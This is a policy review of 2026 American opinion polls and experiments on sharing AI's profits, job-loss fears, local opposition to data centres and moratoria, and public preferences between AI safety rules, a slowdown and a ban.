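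Oddly, independents' support for handing over half of all AI stock in Verasight's poll was 20 points higher than their support for any direct benefit in Just Capital's. The samples differed, but gaps like this also suggest that many people haven't thought about these ideas for long and are reacting to the wording.

Justice Research Group polled just over 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 79% supported rules to make companies share the productivity gains from AI through higher pay, better benefits and shorter hours. Free training for displaced workers had 84% support. The least popular idea was a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for an unemployment fund, which 69% supported.

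Corporate leaders disagree with the public and investors about how companies should use profits from AI. In Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026), 63% of the public and 67% of professional investors wanted companies to reinvest AI-driven profit gains in workers. Corporate leaders prioritized research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%). The investors' answer is surprising, and it shows that investors and workers don't always want opposite things.

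Support is much lower when people tick options on a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports an earlier survey of 1,000 adults in June, also paid for by the polling company, in which 39.9% would ask policymakers to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend. This was the most popular of seven options, narrowly ahead of free retraining (37.3%), easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%) and an end to tax breaks for data centres (35.9%). Fewer people chose a ban on using AI (17.7%) or wanted policymakers to do nothing (8.7%). People can agree with a proposal without being keen enough to pick it from a list, so the dividend is probably acceptable to most Americans but a priority for fewer.

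### Jobs or cash

Just Capital found that nearly every group's first choice for sharing AI's wealth was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The exception was the youngest respondents, who leaned towards public ownership, transfers of shares, and investment in retraining and AI safety. But in Blue Rose Research's survey, people preferred new jobs to money as a response to AI job losses, by 54% to 17%.

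These results are compatible because one question was about dividing wealth and the other was about replacing lost work. A person may consider $1,000 a fair share of AI's profits but a very poor substitute for a job.

The preference for work seems fairly general. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* also reports that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income. Consistent Democratic voters are more inclined than Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters to favour a basic income. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey the Collective Intelligence Project ran with Windfall Trust, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about the same choice. A society with guaranteed jobs and shorter hours appealed to 52%, and one with a guaranteed income to 39%. The participants were internet users, two-thirds of them under 35, so they don't represent the world's population.

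The most common reason respondents gave for sharing AI's wealth, at 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, which is Senator Sanders's argument. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% thought companies owed people for using their personal data. The first and third reasons come close to a grievance about how companies obtained their gains, and more people gave one of those two than thought mainly of job losses.

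*On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (2025) reports three experiments in which more than 7,500 Americans were asked whether they would give up work if they kept receiving their wage. A quarter said no. People were more willing to halve their hours than to stop completely for the same pay, and more willing to take the money from their former employer than from the government. But workers in occupations threatened by automation or offshoring identified less with their jobs and were more willing than other workers to accept the government's money. The workers AI is most likely to replace may therefore be easier to compensate than the average worker.

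### People who expect AI to take their job

The best international evidence on how fear relates to these policies comes from the 2024 Risks that Matter survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 27,000 people in 27 countries estimated how likely an AI tool such as ChatGPT was to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. About 35% thought it likely or very likely, and the share was about the same at every education level. It was over 50% in Turkey and South Korea, but only about 20% in Estonia and Austria.

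The table shows estimated support for four policies to deal with technological change. The estimates adjust for age, sex, education, income, job security and country.

| Policy | AI likely to take own job | AI unlikely to take own job |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | About 60% | About 47% |
| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| More generous unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Nearly half |
| Adult training | About 53% | Over 60% |

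People who fear for their jobs were more supportive of a robot tax, and this was where they differed most from others. They were also more supportive of unemployment benefits, but only slightly. They were less supportive of training, whatever their age or education.

One reason may be that training takes a long time to pay off, and people who expect to lose their jobs soon will need money before then. They may also doubt that any safe job will exist to train for. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, too, very bad news didn't make workers more likely to say they would retrain. So support for retraining in general polls comes disproportionately from people who don't expect to need it.

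Support for these policies varied with attitudes to benefit claimants as well as with fear of AI. People who thought that many claimants don't deserve the money were more supportive of robot taxes and training, and less supportive of basic income and unemployment benefits. This judgement about fairness concerns people on benefits, not AI companies. Someone can want a robot tax because they resent paying others not to work. Richer people were less supportive of basic income and unemployment benefits, but income made no significant difference to support for a robot tax.

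In countries that spend more on social programmes, people who feared for their jobs were less likely to want basic income or unemployment benefits expanded, perhaps because they already had some protection. But their support for robot taxes was about as high there as in other countries. A good safety net doesn't seem to remove the wish to discourage firms from replacing people, which is a reason to doubt that sharing money would.

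These findings are all correlations, and the survey measured fear of losing a job, not a belief that others were gaining unfairly. Other studies don't all find the same pattern. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner found that Australians worried about displacement supported basic income, taxes on technology companies and training together. *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?* (Fan, Ning and He, 2024) describes a Chinese experiment in which people who faced the risk of replacement by robots preferred training to robot taxes, limits on robots and unemployment benefits. They may have been more likely than workers in the OECD's survey to expect retraining to lead to a job.

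### Workers whose own knowledge trains the AI

Companies could also start sharing profits earlier, by paying for the data that goes into an AI system. *Labor as Capital*, a preliminary draft by Cullen, Li and Li (2025), tests how workers react when they learn that employers can use records of their work to train AI.

The participants were 1,039 employed Americans from the survey website Prolific. Everyone watched a short video of AI doing office tasks such as answering customers and drafting presentations. A randomly chosen group also learned from the video that companies can train such systems on data collected by monitoring their employees.

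This information made people more protective of what they know. Among those with useful work information in places such as private emails, the informed group was about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. They were also less likely to agree that employers own what workers produce simply because they pay wages. The informed group was 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individual work, and 3% more likely to accept one in return for a ban on using AI to automate their core tasks.

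Learning how employers could gain from workers' knowledge made workers somewhat more willing to pay for restrictions, at least in a survey. Both groups saw the same AI abilities, so the effect doesn't come just from learning what AI can do. But workers who realise that AI can copy them personally may also feel more replaceable, and the experiment can't separate that fear from a sense of unfairness.

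The researchers then asked the informed group about three policies. The most popular, with 70% support, would give each worker the right to sell their own work data. Most people also supported selling the data collectively, and most supported banning its use for AI. A ban would rule out selling the data for AI, so many respondents must have supported conflicting policies.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the workers' favourite policy could leave them worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two workers know the same things, and that an AI system trained on either one's records would be worth $1,000 to the firm. Once either worker agrees to sell, the other's data adds nothing, so the firm has no reason to pay for it. Neither can therefore demand much, and the finished system then weakens both workers' position in wage negotiations. If they bargain together, their refusal would leave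 the firm with no system, so they can negotiate over the whole $1,000. The model does not include disagreements among the workers, which a real union would have to settle.

### Whether sharing would reduce the demand for rules

If people want AI restricted because they resent its profits, sharing those profits should reduce their support for restrictions. No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying how AI's gains are shared and measuring support for safety rules or a ban.

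In a registered study at Cornell University, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to tell a random half of 1,500 people that AI may raise the returns on assets such as shares and data centres, which wealthier households mostly own. Participants would read this after answering the questions on AI regulation and just before the questions on taxing capital. The study can therefore test whether the information increases support for taxing capital, but not whether it increases support for AI regulation. No results are public yet.

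Gingrich and Wu (2024), in *Comparative political economy of technology adoption*, planned a conjoint experiment in Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Workers would choose between job offers that differ in several ways, including how the firm compensates people it lays off. The experiment could show whether compensation makes workers more willing to accept new technology at their own workplace, but it would not directly measure public support for AI rules.

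Existing polls show that people want AI companies both to share their gains and to follow safety rules. In Verasight's June poll, 69% supported the stock transfer and 81% thought the government should have the power to block the release of a risky AI system. At least half of the public must therefore support both, assuming that the people who saw the version without the senator's name were typical. This shows that most supporters of sharing don't regard it as an alternative to safety rules, though the poll didn't measure whether their views would change after a few years of receiving the money.

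The politicians behind these plans want restrictions on AI as well as a share of its profits. Casar says the country also needs safety protocols against "out-of-control AI", and Warren wants rules against harms such as cyber attacks. Senator Sanders has proposed a moratorium on building data centres.

The factory experiment by Magistro and colleagues changed how fair automation seemed to people but not which policies they wanted. This gives some reason to expect that a dividend would do little to change people's views on regulation, even if it improved their opinion of AI companies. But the experiment didn't cover safety rules or bans, and a yearly payment of $1,000 would be much harder to ignore than the paragraph about a factory that participants read.

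Sharing profits might also weaken regulation by changing the government's incentives. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) make this argument against the public fund in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. A government that owned half of the AI companies would gain whenever their value rose, so it would have a reason to relax rules, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. They cite Norway, where they say the state's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to the fund because they expect favourable policies to be worth more than the shares they give up.

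This is a serious objection to a fund whose commissioners must both protect public safety and keep the fund solvent. Sanders and Schneier would rather share the gains through taxes and influence AI through publicly run models that compete with private ones. But taxes don't remove the problem entirely, because if Casar's jobs agency employed a million people, a rule that cut AI sales would also cut the money for their wages.

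## Opposition to data centres

Most people have no direct say over how AI companies share their profits, but residents can often influence whether one of those companies builds a data centre nearby. Many Americans think a data centre is a bad deal for their area, because the area gets the drawbacks while most of the money goes elsewhere. In 2026 their opposition led to hundreds of local restrictions, a statewide moratorium in New York and a bill for a national one.

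### The bargain as residents see it

A data centre needs land, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling, and it can be noisy. In return, the area gets construction work, a few permanent jobs and some tax revenue. Governments often give up part of that revenue to attract the project. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports one-year losses from data centre tax breaks of $2.5 billion in Georgia, $1.6 billion in Virginia and $1 billion in Texas. The actual losses are smaller if some companies would have built elsewhere without the tax breaks.

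In a focus group run by the think tank Third Way, participants felt that they had to give more than they would get from data centres, and that the benefits would go to someone else. People have a similar grievance about AI's profits in general. Opponents also put some of the blame on officials. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), said rural Texans had noticed that the officials closing their schools for lack of money were also giving billions to data centres.

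Secrecy can make a deal seem unfair whatever its terms. In Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, the mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer Applied Digital in July 2025. In an interview for *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026), local campaigner Michael Swartz said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Applied Digital replied that it brings jobs and economic benefits and holds more public meetings than the law requires.

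Defenders of data centres also point to Loudoun County, Virginia. *Panic! At the Data Center*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, notes that the county had the largest concentration of data centres before the AI boom and is one of the country's wealthiest. Data centres and prosperity can therefore go together, but Loudoun is also a suburb of Washington with many well-paid professionals, so a former mill town can't count on the same result.

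Building unions have a stronger interest in data centre jobs than most residents do, because most of the work comes during construction. An electrician can find steady work by moving from one site to the next, but most of the jobs in each town end when the data centre opens.

People are more likely to associate a nearby data centre with potential harms than with economic benefits. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports that if a company proposed one nearby, 59% of respondents would think of higher energy or water prices and 50% of environmental damage, compared with 27% for jobs and 27% for tax revenue.

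### Whether data centres raise household bills

The evidence that data centres have raised household bills is weaker than many people assume. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Understanding How Residents Truly Feel About Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of residential electricity data by the same researchers, who concluded that data centres were "mostly not yet" raising bills in the state. The data covered only New Jersey and ended in 2024, so they don't show what has happened elsewhere or since.

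In principle, a data centre can raise or lower electricity bills. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, mostly for power lines, and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of those costs. A data centre then starts buying another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If it needs new lines costing $15 million a year and everyone shares the cost, the figure falls to 9.2 cents. If the lines cost $40 million a year, it rises to 11.2 cents. If the data centre pays for its own lines as well as its share of the old ones, the figure falls to 8 cents.

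Electricity itself may also become more expensive if demand grows faster than generating capacity. The effect on bills therefore depends on how much spare capacity an area has and who pays for new equipment, so a deal that keeps costs low in one state does little to reassure people in another.

Personal experience is a poor guide to how much data centres add to household bills. NationofChange quotes a resident of the Oneonta area in New York whose bill rose from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026. Bills like that are a hardship, but these two are from autumn and the height of summer, and they don't show how much of the rise came from data centres.

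### How quickly opposition grew

In a survey from February and March 2026, 21% of Americans said they would support new data centres in their area and 49% said they would oppose them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). By June and July, support had fallen to 14% and opposition had risen to 61%.

Other national polls give quite different figures. Fortune (2026) reports a Gallup survey from March in which 71% opposed data centres, while only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey in which supporters outnumbered opponents. In an August 2026 poll by ITIF and a partner, data centres were the least popular of ten kinds of local development, but only 46% opposed them.

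Much of the disagreement comes from people who don't take a side. The last column of the table leaves them out.

| Survey | Support | Oppose | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, November 2025 | 40% | 32% | 44% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 14% | 61% | 81% |
| ITIF, August 2026 | 26% | 46% | 64% |

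Annenberg and Gallup therefore found almost the same thing in the spring. Question wording probably explains some of the remaining differences. Clark and Halsey (2026) also used YouGov, and found over 60% of registered voters opposed in December 2025, a month after the survey in the first row. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a month. Clark and Halsey asked about *AI* data centres, while the November survey listed a data centre alongside a car factory, a warehouse and a petrochemical plant.

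Only the two Annenberg surveys used the same question at different times. Between them, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but neither people's expectations of AI nor their demand for regulation changed significantly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that heavy users of AI were about as opposed as people who hadn't used it (60% and 64%), even though the heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. So a growing dislike of AI itself is unlikely to explain the increase.

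### Bills, quality of life or the AI industry

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned local resources, 22% quality of life, 20% living costs and 16% pollution, according to The Washington Times (2026). Negative views of AI in general were expressed by 14%. Resentment of the companies' profits isn't among the reported reasons, although some people who complained about costs may have been thinking about who was causing them.

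The Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere designed the November survey to work out which beliefs mattered most to support for data centres. He asked 1,000 people how a data centre would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that people who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data centre than those who expected higher ones. That difference fell by about half once Ansolabehere controlled for the other beliefs. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

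This result is less informative than it sounds, because the question about quality of life partly measures opposition itself. People who dislike the idea of a data centre for any reason will probably say it would make life worse. The question also covers noise, traffic and pollution, and arguably bills.

In a randomised experiment, researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. They concluded that people judge the other three by the pros and cons of the facility, but treat a proposed data centre as a question about the whole AI industry (summarised in the institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026). A person can like a chatbot and still dislike the company that makes it, so this need not conflict with the Annenberg finding on heavy users.

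Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, varied the features of proposed data centres in a German conjoint experiment. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. They may object to profits going abroad or worry about foreign control of their data, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

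### Whether a better offer changes people's minds

If opponents mainly object to the terms, better terms should win many of them over. In June 2026, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be for them to support one. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would need more than $1 million. Since the whole sample was about 3,200 people, that group is roughly 18% of all adults.

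The institute calls public support "costly", and paying everyone in a median-sized county would take $240 million. But in a place as small as Harwood, $10,000 each would come to about $9.4 million, which is very little for a multibillion-dollar project. The true cost could be higher, because naming a price in a survey is easier than accepting a cheque while the neighbours are protesting. It could also be lower, because people invited to name their own price have an incentive to start high.

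Public support also seems to depend on the source of the electricity. Climate Power (2026), a climate advocacy group, found that opponents outnumbered supporters by 16 points when data centres ran on fossil fuels, while supporters led by 25 points when they ran on clean energy. Some politicians have asked for a related concession. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has courted data centres but now wants developers to supply their own energy or pay for new generation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say*.

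Other tests provide weaker evidence. The Rainey Center, a think tank, told voters about possible benefits and asked whether these made them more or less supportive. The share who became more supportive exceeded the share who became less so by 28 points for community benefits such as local jobs and funds, by 22 for a pledge to protect people from higher bills, and by 33 for upgrades to the grid. People who already supported data centres could also answer "more supportive", so these figures don't show how many opponents became supporters. Rewiring America's *Voters are skeptical of data centers, but they support Homegrown Energy* (2026) reports that 74% of registered voters would require data centres to invest in household energy upgrades, but people who want no data centres at all could also support that requirement.

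AI safety guardrails, a non-financial offer, also appear to reduce opposition to data centres. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. In the poll, 57% would keep out a data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, and 21% would allow it. With guardrails attached, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it. The institute works on the risks of advanced AI, and stressing that the first data centre had "no" AI-specific rules may have made it sound worse.

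The institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data centre with guardrails. Those shares are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 47%. They seem to come from a different question, in which people chose between a data centre with rules and one without, and 74% chose the one with rules. People could make that choice without wanting either data centre.

These results suggest that many opponents would accept a data centre on better terms, but that a large minority would not. The people who respond to guardrails are harder to classify. They may fear AI, or they may only want companies they distrust to be held accountable.

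### What local and state moratoria do

Most American restrictions on data centres are local. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 moratoria and other restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Councils and other local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. The paper classifies 502 of the 603 as active and another 46 as extended. The count is provisional because 234 records in the underlying data are flagged for further checking.

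In a typical case, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, voted unanimously on 3 March 2026 to pause new applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days. Residents had complained that large data centres would use a lot of power and give little back. Two projects already seeking permits could continue under the old rules. The pause was due to expire at the end of August unless the council extended it.

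New York went further in June 2026, when its legislature passed a bill with a one-year halt on permits. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reports that the bill also included measures to protect households. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that temporarily halts projects needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. The halt can last up to a year, so it should end by July 2027 unless the state renews it. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) says the wider package would also make developers contribute to grid upgrades and would reconsider their tax incentives. Maine's legislature had approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

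It's hard to tell how much construction these measures prevent. Miklian found that among projects where a local government in the same county adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, 16% had started, compared with 47% of other projects. But most projects in the first group were new and had had little time to start. After adjusting for announcement date and size, the gap was about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Ten of the 24 cancelled projects in the first group were cancelled before the restriction was adopted.

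In 256 of the 445 counties, Miklian found no record of any proposed project, so officials there were apparently not rejecting a bad offer. They may have wanted time to write rules, or they may have wanted to keep data centres out whatever the terms.

### Forty-two questions on the November ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 39 places across eight states answered 42 questions specifically about data centres, and the side opposing development won every time. According to Miklian, the opposing side's share of the vote ranged from 60% to 88%, with a median of 77%. Thirty-two of the questions were binding. Voters approved all 26 binding proposals for bans, moratoria or conditions on developers, and rejected all six that would have allowed particular projects or arrangements.

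Support for the restrictive side differed little by party. About three-quarters of the places had voted for Donald Trump in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, 80% supported the restrictive side, compared with 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65%.

Other counts include one victory for the pro-development side, in Harwood, where voters rejected an amendment to the town's charter by 325 to 105. The amendment would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects of any kind, but it would not have banned them or affected the data centre already under construction. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor, who opposed the amendment, has rejected the idea that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres.

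These places don't represent the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where somebody already cares about the issue. In Ohio, for example, 21 municipalities voted on data centres, and the Conserve Ohio campaign helped many of them draft the wording (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). Even so, the median result is close to the 81% opposition that Annenberg found in the summer among people who took a side.

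The votes also show that people will act on this issue when it takes little effort. Only about 3% of participants in the 2024 petition experiment signed a petition, but someone already at the polls can vote on a local measure in a few extra seconds.

### A national freeze and the conditions for ending it

Senator Sanders, who also wants the public to own half of the AI industry, announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, on 25 March 2026. She introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) noted that the bill had little chance of advancing in either chamber when they announced it.

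The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover other sites above 20 megawatts if they have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. There is no end date. The freeze would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

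- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and effective;
- workers benefit from AI's economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and share the companies' wealth with the public;
- new data centres don't raise household bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities approve.

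The new law would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

The bill therefore combines safety regulation, a demand to share AI's profits and better terms for people living near data centres, and people could support it for any of these reasons. Its findings also mix economic and safety arguments, citing both the personal fortunes of five technology billionaires and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out".

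Ocasio-Cortez calls the prohibition temporary, but some of the conditions for lifting it would be very hard to meet. One is a law that prevents job displacement. Taken literally, this would require stopping AI from replacing workers, which is much of the reason companies buy it. A Congress that wanted to restart construction could interpret the condition loosely or repeal the moratorium.

### Limits on buildings and rules for AI

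Moratoria like Birmingham's and New York's restrict where and when companies can build. They don't require anybody to test an AI model, report an accident or delay a release. A company could train a dangerous model in an existing data centre without breaking either moratorium, and both could apply to a new data centre that only stored medical records, if it was big enough.

Such measures might still affect safety indirectly. If enough places refused data centres, companies would have less computing power, and AI might advance more slowly, which would give regulators more time. But a developer that can't build in one county can look for another, and one that already has permission may still be able to build. A national freeze would be harder to avoid, and the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so that companies couldn't move abroad instead.

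Only the national bill among these measures calls for checks on AI models before release, and it makes them a condition for ending the freeze. Until Congress passed a separate law to create the checks, companies could keep training and releasing models in their existing data centres.

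## Rules, a slowdown or a stop in American opinion of late 2026

When pollsters offer Americans several ways to control AI, most choose safety rules or slower development over a complete stop. It's harder to tell whether they do so because they think AI is dangerous, expect it to eliminate jobs, or resent the people who will profit.

### A louder debate and a steady majority

The autumn polls followed a surge of public attention to AI risk. In early September, whistleblowers from leading AI companies warned of catastrophic dangers, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Later that month, Senator Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and pause advanced AI until new federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Even leaders of the companies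 building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because he thought China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

In a CBS News poll published on 18 September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). One likely reason is that people were optimistic about AI's scientific advances, which a stop would cut off. They were also concerned that AI may take jobs. A slowdown would delay both job losses and disasters, so people could choose it for either reason.

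The Associated Press and the research centre NORC questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were happy with the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The surge of attention doesn't seem to have increased the share who think AI is moving too fast. In February, 63% already said so, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew's results also include 16% who weren't sure, while AP-NORC's can include very few such people. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75%, so the share may even have fallen since then. More likely, many unsure people choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. The Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, higher than either, according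 to Tech Newsday.

Americans also wanted caution well before the autumn. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid mistakes, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed and would accept some mistakes. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

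The surge may still have changed how seriously people take the risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* describes growing concern, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) indicates how widespread it was by mid-September. A question about pace wouldn't detect this change, since someone who thought in February that AI was moving too fast because of jobs could have given the same answer in September because of whistleblowers.

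### Why two priorities at 80% can't be separated

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated minimising environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, as Fortune reports.

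Respondents could give every goal the top rating, so the figures don't show whether jobs and safety matter equally to people who want AI controlled. If 80% gave the top rating to jobs and 80% gave it to safety, at least 60% gave it to both. We can't tell from the totals which goal those people would give up, or whether they would still want rules if one of the two worries disappeared.

The most informative respondents are those who care about one goal but not the other. Each of these two groups can make up at most 20% of the sample, or about 430 people. AP-NORC could check whether people who care only about human control are more likely to think AI is moving too fast than people who care only about workers. This would still be a correlation, but it would be more useful than two matching totals.

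The phrase "human control" is ambiguous too. It might make someone think of an AI system that escapes its makers, or of a manager who lets software decide whom to fire. The same person can have both worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, a film about machines that turn against humans.

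Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high importance to human control and to protecting workers, so neither priority explains why 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Republicans were more likely to prioritise economic growth and competition with China, both of which a slowdown could harm, while Democrats were more likely to prioritise the environment. Some Republicans may also have followed Trump, who opposes slowing down.

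Republicans who don't want a slowdown may still want safety rules. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 76% said they prioritised safety over innovation in AI, and 12% said they prioritised innovation. Safety was the choice of 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans.

An earlier Fox News poll, in May, offered a broader alternative to innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% of registered voters thought AI regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. The public interest could include a fair share of the profits, while "safety" suggests physical harm to most people. If resentment of profits accounted for much of the support, "safety" should have attracted clearly fewer people than "the public interest". It didn't, although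 the two polls were four months apart and only the September results include an option for people who weren't sure.

The results by age are harder to interpret. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over. But Fox News found that 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

One explanation is that general rules to protect the public may seem unlikely to help with young people's worries about work. In YouGov's May poll, young adults were more likely than older people to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. However, young people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, according to CBS News (2026), so they may fear for their own careers without expecting mass unemployment.

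### Expecting unemployment and wanting regulation

Verasight's April survey of registered voters offers a rough test of whether expecting job losses makes people want rules. In the survey, 57% wanted AI "significantly regulated", 34% wanted some regulation, and 78% expected AI to increase unemployment. The table, based on Verasight's published figures, shows how answers to both questions varied between groups.

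| Group | Want significant regulation | Expect more unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Voted in the 2024 general election | 59% | 78% |
| Did not vote in 2024 | 50% | 78% |
| Voted in a 2024 primary | 71% | 79% |
| Democrats | 65% | 81% |
| Republicans | 54% | 74% |

General election voters and non-voters had the same expectations about unemployment, but voters were 9 points more likely to want significant regulation. Primary voters, who choose the parties' candidates, favoured regulation far more than the sample as a whole but were almost exactly as worried about jobs. So something other than expected job losses must explain why these groups differ on regulation.

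Expected job losses may still raise support for regulation in every group, even though a belief that nearly everyone holds can't explain differences between groups. In a CBS News survey of 2,500 adults in March, people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want it restricted, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026). General pessimism could also produce that pattern, since the Annenberg surveys found that people who expect AI to be bad for the country want more regulation.

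Trust in the companies may explain more of what sets primary voters apart. Only 37% of primary voters thought AI companies should be primarily responsible for safety, compared with 46% of people who didn't vote in a primary. Verasight suggests that politically engaged voters trust the companies less and don't want them to regulate themselves. These voters may resent the companies' profits, or they may just as easily believe that no industry should check its own work, however fairly it shares its money.

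Of the other industries Verasight asked about, only pharmaceuticals had a larger share of voters who wanted significant regulation. AI ranked well above social media, and also above casinos, sports betting and stock trading. Verasight interprets the gap with social media as a sign that people think AI poses a more serious kind of risk. That's plausible, but people resent drug prices as well as fearing unsafe drugs, so the comparison with drug companies may also point to economic concerns about AI.

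### Mandatory standards against a ban

The strongest option in Verasight's survey was "significant" regulation, so the 57% who chose it probably include people who would prefer a ban. A survey would have to offer both options to distinguish the two groups.

In June the AI Policy Institute put a series of such choices to 1,007 likely voters. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* reports their answers as follows.

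| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or an outright ban | 66% | 21% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

About a fifth of likely voters therefore preferred a ban to mandatory standards, more than twice the share who preferred no regulation to standards. Those who preferred a ban might fear a catastrophe, hate the industry or doubt that anybody would enforce the standards.

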